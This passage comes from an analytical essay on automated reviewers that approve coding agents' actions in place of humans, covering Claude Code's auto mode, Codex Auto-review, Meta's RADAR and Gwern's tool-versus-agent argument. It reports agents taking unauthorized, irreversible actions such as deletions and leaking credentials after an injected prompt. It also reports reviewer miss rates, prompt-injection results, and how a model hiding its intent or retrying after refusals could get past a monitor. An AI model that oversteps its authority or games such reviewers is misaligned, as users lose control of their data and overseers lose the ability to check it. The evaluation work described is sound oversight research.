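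The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents about nine misses out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the reviewer might do better or worse on those.

### Seeing the danger and misjudging consent

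In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, for example by treating one earlier approval as covering a similar new action. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but didn't find a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

According to the current documentation, a user's approval counts only if it names both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history) is not enough unless the user also names the branch. An approval normally covers one action. Anthropic has also added a category of "hard denies", which includes sending code or passwords to outsiders, that users cannot approve in auto mode. To do any of these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

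Users can learn from a stricter standard how to word an approval, which makes a mistaken one easier to recognize. The reviewer may still apply the standard incorrectly.

### Three refusals in a row

After a refusal, the session continues, and the agent gets a reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the harness prompts the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. In a run with no user to prompt, the action stays blocked and the agent carries on with other work.

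Without a limit on attempts, an agent could keep trying until the reviewer made a mistake. If the reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 43% (1 − 0.83³). Real attempts resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower, but verdicts can vary even on the same actions. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 unauthorized actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

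The person who takes over may be a weaker reviewer than the model, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the commands that auto mode blocked. It would make sense to show this person the fullest approval screen, including the refused attempts and the reason for each refusal, because they may not know what the agent has been doing.

### Auto-review in Codex

When the Codex agent asks to leave its sandbox, Auto-review approves or refuses the request in place of the user, but it doesn't enlarge the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way forward after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other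 three.

The user faced three requests instead of the 720 that manual approval would have required. This 240-fold reduction is in line with OpenAI's overall figure of about 200-fold.

OpenAI reports that Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions, 99.3% of prompt injections and 96.1% of a harder set of monitoring tests. The first two figures come from artificial examples, because OpenAI's own work contained too few dangerous actions to measure. The prompt-injection figure covers three kinds of attack, but the rate was 90.2% across a wider set that included deletions and tampering with data, although OpenAI considered most of the extra misses not serious enough to block. In the monitoring tests, a run counted as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in it, which is easier than refusing the harmful one.

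Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. This suggests a wrongful refusal rate of about 0.9%, but only if the staff were right to approve every request. Since people approve many requests without reading them, some of the refusals may have been correct and the staff's approvals mistaken.

OpenAI doesn't treat the reviewer as a guarantee. Its testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and the reviewer doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, even harmful ones. Trębacz and colleagues also warn against relying on it to stop a model that is hiding its intentions, because such a model could make its requests look harmless.

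Codex also has a refusal limit. It interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

### Results from outside tests

Outside tests have produced very different rates, depending mostly on what they tested.

The lowest miss rates are for deliberate attacks. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, made 720 prompt injection attempts. None succeeded against auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. Most of Claude's resistance came from the agents themselves, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode. Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs tests, and Simon Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported that the security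 researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time.

Miss rates are much higher when the user's request is ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode let through 81.0% of unauthorized actions. Some of these were edits inside the project, which the reviewer never sees, but the reviewer also missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions it did review. The study used deliberately ambiguous requests, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use and aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

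Yang and colleagues found similar problems in three products, including Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. The reviewers approved 54% of unauthorized actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. When they judged the same actions again, with and without a sentence stating the limits of the request, the results were:

| Product | Missed, limits unstated | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly refused, limits unstated | Wrongly refused, limits stated |
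|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Adding one sentence greatly reduced both kinds of error, which few changes to a reviewer can do. Of the 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the reviewers had to enforce rules that nobody had told them.

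A stronger model didn't reliably help. It missed slightly more in Codex and Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 out of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model didn't give a full verdict, which the harness treats as a refusal. By contrast, OpenAI reports that more powerful models were better at recognizing risk and judging what the user intended in its own evaluations, which may have contained more evidence of the user's wishes.

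Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. In 384 new runs with the extra sentence, none of the three agents proposed an unauthorized action. For the old branches, telling the agent to "delete only my own branches, and only on this machine" would probably help more than a better reviewer.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

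Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a production database. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so how often harm occurs across all sessions also depends on how many sessions the safety systems flag. If they flagged 100 of every 10,000 manually approved sessions, about 6.3 of those would contain serious harm. If they flagged 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, about 7.2 would, making auto mode more dangerous. The ranking reverses if auto mode sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged (6.3 ÷ 2.4), which could happen if, for example, blocked commands tend to trigger flags. Anthropic doesn't report the flagging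 rates or the number of sessions.

Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode wasn't yet the default. People who work on production systems may have kept manual approval because a mistake there could do so much damage, and their sessions would then contain more serious harm whoever did the approving. The comparison could instead be biased against auto mode if people saved it for long, ambitious tasks. The result is still useful because it comes from real projects, unlike the experiment with paid testers. But it doesn't show that switching a given user to auto mode would cut their serious incidents by more than half.

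### The change of default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another mode kept it, though some got a prompt inviting them to switch. On October 22, Anthropic announced that it would make the same change in most of its other Claude apps the next week, on the same plans.

Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which checked the product on November 12. Runs started by a program with no user present still begin in Manual mode, as do sessions in organizations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law.

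Comparing the same accounts before and after auto mode became the default would be a better way to measure the effect. Many users moved to auto mode without choosing it, so this comparison would remove much of the selection problem. Anthropic would also need to account for the new models and features that arrived over the same months.

### The argument for an attentive reviewer

The argument for replacing the person with a second model starts from results like those of Anthropic's experiment, in which auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands and testers caught 13.6%. On this view, a person's approval matters because it prevents harm, so whichever of the two prevents more harm should do the approving.

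Trębacz and colleagues add that the reviewer should be separate from the agent. The agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat approval as another obstacle. The reviewer's only job is to decide whether the action should run.

The case for an automated reviewer depends on what it replaces. Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for someone who would otherwise use bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He is still uneasy about the 11% of dangerous commands it missed in the experiment, and would rather give agents no access to data or tools that could do harm.

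The argument is strongest for dangers that anyone could recognize from the request, such as sending stored passwords to an unknown address. It is weaker when the danger depends on what a particular user wants, as the tests with ambiguous requests show.

### The argument for keeping a person

People who want to keep a human approver care about consent as well as harm. A user who approves deleting four named branches has decided to delete them, but nobody has made that decision when a model infers from "clean up old branches" that the user wouldn't mind, even if the model is right. The user is also the only one who knows the unstated limits that the reviewers kept missing.

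A defender of auto mode can answer that someone who presses a key without reading hasn't really decided either, and that users would do better to state their limits at the start. That works for limits they can foresee, but others come up only during the work, and then somebody has to ask the user about them.

A user's own words can also mislead. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Claude sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A reviewer that looks for the user's consent would find it in that prompt. A human approver might have done no better, since the employee had already been fooled. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's access would have stopped the credentials from being sent.

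Accountability is a separate concern, because a company whose agent deletes a customer's data needs to know who was responsible for allowing it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends naming the person or role that owns each consequential decision before setting up any review. A model can't fill that role, because nobody can discipline it or hold it liable. Hightower's newsletter on agent engineering points out that a company with the security rule "the developer approves each action" stopped following it when the default changed. The company could make someone accountable for the reviewing model's settings, but that person would be accountable for a policy and would never have seen the deletion.

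A reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent, and in Claude Code both are usually Claude models. If the standard reviewer is unavailable, the agent's own model may do the reviewing. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* requires the reviewing model to come from a different company, which should reduce shared errors but may not eliminate them. Human and AI reviewers can share errors too. Anthropic's testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands.

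Attackers gain an advantage when millions of people rely on the same reviewer. An attacker can install Claude Code, test attacks against auto mode until one works, and then use it on everyone who relies on auto mode. Human reviewers miss more, but they don't all miss the same attack at once.

### Decisions to leave with people

Anthropic still recommends careful human review of high-stakes changes to production systems, and says auto mode does not replace it. A hurried approval would add very little to the automated check.

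Claude Code lets users keep some decisions while auto mode handles the rest. An ask rule still prompts the user, and an organization can require a person's approval for certain outside services. By default, the automated reviewer also blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved.

A team could therefore let auto mode review everyday commands and add an ask rule for deployments to production. Because text rules can miss a command written in an unusual way, the team should also withhold the production password from the agent until a named engineer has approved the deployment. For the old branches, the team could protect `release-2024` on the server, so nobody can delete it without changing the server's settings.

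## What approval costs and whether people keep it

Every decision a team leaves to a person takes some of that person's time, and the agent often has to wait for the answer. A competitor who skips approval saves that time and avoids the wait. Even if Karnofsky was right that an AI that only reports is safer, people might not keep using one.

### Gwern's economic argument

Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that leave every action to a person will lose out to systems that act on their own. One reason is that people want results, not advice. A driver who opens Google Maps, Karnofsky's example, wants to reach the destination and would prefer not to drive. A trader has little use for even excellent advice about which stock to hold for the next few microseconds, because a person can't act on it in time.

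Another reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the steps that stay slow take up more of the total time. In Gwern's example, a person overseeing a trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision. However fast the program becomes, the firm can at most double its trading speed, while a rival without the person has no such limit.

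Human involvement can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, people chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, they mostly picked from the program's suggestions, which still helped a great deal. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. In He and colleagues' experiment, people who edited good plans also made them worse on average.

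Chess, though, gives a human partner unusually little to add, because all the relevant information is on the board and the only goal is to win. A user approving a deletion may know something the agent doesn't, such as which release customers still use. Human review can therefore stay useful long after the agent has become the better programmer.

Gwern's other main argument is that systems that act learn better, because they can choose what information to collect next. An agent that needs approval before every test run learns less in an hour, and its next proposal is worse. A designer can avoid most of this loss by letting the agent read files and run tests freely in a sandbox, and requiring approval only for actions that affect anything outside it.

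Gwern adds that an agent can always do as well as a system that only advises, since it can choose not to act. This assumes the agent has learned when to hold back, which many users would dispute.

### How faster agents raise the price of approval

Suppose an agent works on a task for 60 minutes and waits another 15 for approvals, so the task takes 75 minutes. If a new model does the same work ten times as fast, the task takes 21 minutes, so it is finished only about 3.6 times as fast. Even an agent that worked instantly would still wait 15 minutes, so no agent could finish the task more than five times as fast.

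The benefit of removing the approvals grows as the agent speeds up:

| Agent's working time | Total with approvals | Total without approvals | Speedup from removing approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 75 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.25 times |
| 6 minutes | 21 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.5 times |
| 0.6 minutes | 15.6 minutes | 0.6 minutes | 26 times |

A user who tolerates approvals today may drop them after an upgrade, even though the approvals take no longer and the danger is the same.

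The 15 minutes could also be much longer, because a ten-second decision can hold up an agent for hours if nobody is there to make it. Vorwerck describes an agent at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. One unanswered approval request at 10:05 could have held it up for the rest of the night.

People who run several agents at once care more about their own attention than about waiting. If all 15 minutes are reviewing time, each agent needs 15 minutes of attention in every 75, so one person doing nothing else can supervise five agents. If the agents work ten times as fast, each needs 15 minutes in every 21, and one person can't keep up with two.

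A designer can reduce the approval time that Amdahl's law treats as fixed. The harness could combine several requests or let the agent do unrelated work while a request waits. An automated reviewer can also handle most requests, as OpenAI's does. The argument from Amdahl's law is therefore much stronger against approving every action than against approving a few.

### Ten thousand agents

OpenAI (2026) reported in September that about 10,000 coordinating agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents worked largely autonomously, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

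The agents ran for at most 880,000 agent-hours, which assumes every agent ran for the full 88 hours. At that limit, one ten-second approval per agent-hour would have taken about 2,400 hours of human time. OpenAI would have needed 28 people approving requests without a break for all 88 hours, or about 83 people working eight-hour shifts.

Even that assumes very few approval requests. If each agent acted every ten seconds and a reviewer spent ten seconds on each action, OpenAI would have needed one reviewer on duty per agent.

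At $150 an hour, the lighter schedule would cost about $370,000, or 42 cents per agent-hour. The cost per agent-hour doesn't rise with the number of agents, so a well-funded project could pay it. Getting useful decisions would be harder, because each reviewer would face a request from a different agent every ten seconds and have no time to learn what led to it.

OpenAI said its safeguards for the run were monitoring and isolation. The agents also produced a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Mathematics suits this approach unusually well, because a wrong step in an isolated system harms nobody and the checker will reject it. A check at the end would come too late if 10,000 agents were emailing customers.

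### What users do with approval requests

Claude Code users had removed many of their own approval gates before auto mode became the default. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Most of these rules were broad. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% had a rule such as "any command that starts with python", which permits almost as much. If both figures are shares of all active users, as Anthropic's wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote an allow-rule had in effect allowed every shell command.

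Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This figure is harder to interpret because it covers anyone who had ever done either, and the two choices are very different. Someone who once told Claude Code to stop asking about a harmless test command counts the same as someone who turned off every prompt.

The share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, 25%, is a better measure of how many people work without approvals. The share of people who work this way could be higher or lower, because heavy users start more sessions.

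Some people who dislike the prompts still want to keep some of them. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro hated the constant prompts, but that skipping them altogether was too dangerous for the company to permit. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer there, built a prototype that sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person over Slack.

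### Does removing approvals increase output?

Anthropic reports that customers on its Team and Enterprise plans who adopted auto mode "ship" about 25% more pull requests. It doesn't say whether "ship" means opened or merged, or whether the comparison is with other users or with the same users earlier.

An effect of that size is plausible. In the example above, removing the approvals cuts a task from 75 minutes to 60, so the agent finishes 25% more tasks in the same time. The times in that example are invented, so the match is a coincidence.

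Self-selection could explain much of the difference. People who try a new automation feature early may already use agents more, or have work that suits long unattended runs. If adopters would have shipped 15% more pull requests anyway, auto mode added about 9% (1.25 ÷ 1.15), and it added nothing if they would have shipped 25% more. Anthropic doesn't describe any adjustment for this.

A fair test of auto mode would turn it on for a random half of a company's engineers. It should also measure more than the number of pull requests, because an agent can split the same work into more of them. Each pull request normally needs a review before it is merged, so some of the time engineers save on approving actions may become extra review work for their colleagues.

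### Meta's shortage of reviewers

This has already happened at Meta, where AI agents helped programmers write far more code than their colleagues could promptly review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, 2026) report that over one year the average change merged by a person grew by 105.9% in lines of code. Changes per developer rose by 51%, and they attribute more than 80% of that rise to AI agents. If both figures cover the same kind of change, the average developer now produces about three times as much code for others to review.

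Reviewers fell behind. The share of changes that got a review within 24 hours dropped, and some large groups had thousands waiting. Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which merges some changes without human review. A change written by an AI agent has to pass three checks:

1. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act (a US law on corporate financial reporting) and code that requires additional reviews. The change must also come from an approved automated source.
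2. A statistical model ranks the change by its risk of causing a production incident. For sources with a strong safety record, the change usually has to be among the safest 50%. For others, it has to be among the safest 20%.
3. A language model reads the code. It approves only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it finds no sign of risk.

A change that passes all three checks merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A change that fails any of them goes to a person. This reverses the usual approval gate, because a change that passes goes ahead unless someone objects. When nobody looks, the delay takes no reviewer time but also gives no protection.

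When the paper was written, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Programmers later reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and those RADAR had reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate.

These rates don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do. Meta chose changes it expected to be safe, so they should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. A better test would send a random sample of the qualifying changes to human reviewers. Meta's experts did examine the incidents, though, and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them.

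The effect on speed is also unclear. Adams and colleagues report that the median time to finish a change fell by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that changes with human review took several times as long. They also report a 35% reduction in median review time, which is possible.

Meta has also loosened the system over time. It raised one risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and one part of the company in effect skips the risk score for automated changes. Adams and colleagues say safety didn't get worse and see room to relax cautious thresholds gradually. That is sensible if the record is good, but it could also reduce human review to very little without anyone deciding that it should.

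### Complaints about agents that don't ask

Users who dislike constant prompts still complain when an agent acts without permission. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026. Among them, a language model found 6,623 reports of agents handling a task in a way the user hadn't expected.

In 4.2% of the reports, an agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking. Only 1.2% were about agents that asked too much. Another 7.5% described agents that did work outside the task, and 11.5% described agents that departed from the expected course, such as an approved plan.

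Mittal and colleagues warn that these shares don't show how often each problem happens. People are probably more likely to post about an agent that deletes a database than about one that asks an unnecessary question. Those who find the prompts annoying can also switch them off instead of posting.

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read descriptions of only five kinds of failure, so 14 to 17 people rated each kind. They rated asking unnecessarily among the least severe, at an average of 1.9 out of 5. They rated bypassing a security control the most severe, at 4.2, and it made them especially reluctant to delegate again.

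Unnecessary prompts may grow from a minor nuisance into a serious one by the hundredth time, which a survey about single incidents can't capture. People can want an agent to ask before it does something drastic and still turn off a system that asks about everything, so the survey answers are compatible with the behavior of Claude Code users.

After an agent overstepped its authority, people often restricted its permissions. One participant also started checking every changed line before saving it to the project, "rather than trusting the agent's summary". Another began requiring approval before the agent expanded a task.

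But people who had experienced a failure also rated it less serious than people who had only imagined one did, and they were more willing to delegate again. This suggests that a few incidents won't necessarily make users return to manual approval. The survey probably overstates this tolerance, because its participants were frequent users, and anyone who gave up on agents after a serious failure would have been missed.

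### Approvals that people choose to keep

The engineers Vorwerck interviewed use auto mode for most of their work but make exceptions. Kai Zhou uses it for all his coding, but he switches auto mode off when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf, and he checks each review before it goes out.

Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. He doesn't like Claude acting on his behalf when he is communicating with another person.

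Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, checks every action by hand when an agent works on production infrastructure. He weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck.

Anthropic published these interviews to promote auto mode, so it had little reason to look for people who keep manual approval. That makes the exceptions more convincing, but three people are too few to show how common such exceptions are.

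Purchases are another exception, at least with OpenAI's models, which come with the written confirmation policy by default.

Manual approval has been less durable as a company default. Anthropic at first left auto mode off by default for Enterprise customers so that administrators could review the change, but by November it was the default for them too. To keep manual approval, a company's administrators now have to choose another default or disable auto mode.

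### What European law requires

The law can keep an approval step in place even when users would rather remove it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and certain listed uses, such as remote biometric identification. An agent that cleans up a programmer's code branches wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

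Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A company could therefore let a high-risk system act without approval if someone can watch it and intervene in time.

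The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must each verify and confirm a match before an organization acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14, to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

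One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

The law therefore can't explain why European companies have kept approval gates so far, except where they are preparing for it early or other laws apply. It also doesn't guarantee that a required approval will be careful, since two people can both confirm a match without looking closely.

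### How Gwern's prediction has turned out

In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion held 11 years after Karnofsky's 2012 post, one commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, which at first mostly produced answers for people to use. But the commenter thought Gwern was ultimately winning, because developers were turning generative models into agents as fast as they could.

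Gwern's prediction has since proved largely right for single actions. People no longer approve most shell commands in Claude Code, and many routine code changes at Meta merge without human review. Gwern also expected people to accept a replacement that was worse in many ways if it was much faster or cheaper. An automated reviewer is such a replacement when it knows less than the user about what the user wants, although it caught far more of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment than people did.

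The approvals that remain mostly involve production systems, messages to other people, purchases and regulated code. Reversibility only partly explains this pattern, because it helps determine whether an action is checked but not whether a person checks it. Auto mode lets an agent edit most project files without any check because the user can undo the edits, but it also lets a model, rather than a person, decide whether to allow many commands that nobody can undo.

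The size of the possible harm explains more about when people keep approval than responsibility does. Kunsman is responsible for all his agents' work, but he checks every action only when a mistake could damage production systems. Meta similarly sends riskier changes to people for review and lets the safest ones through without it.

Magnussen reviews even ordinary Slack messages, seemingly because he cares about speaking for himself. Most of these messages could do little damage, so harm doesn't explain his reviewing them. An automated reviewer can't speak for him, however accurate it becomes.

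The law seems to keep human approval in place regardless of risk. At Meta, a person still reviews trivial changes to code covered by the financial-reporting law, even if the risk model ranks them among the safest. This is the clearest case of human approval lasting under competitive pressure, because a company can't simply drop a legal control to save time.

Gwern allowed for such exceptions, writing that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once might slow or stop the move to agents, but that the pressure would always be there. This makes his prediction hard to refute, since it would hold whether approval steps disappear or many of them survive.

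Meta's looser threshold and Anthropic's change for Enterprise customers both suggest that the remaining approval requirements are shrinking. The best evidence against Gwern's view would be an approval that people keep for years even though they could legally drop it and save time. Kunsman's checks on production systems may turn out to be such an approval, but at the time of the latest evidence, auto mode had been the default for only a few months.
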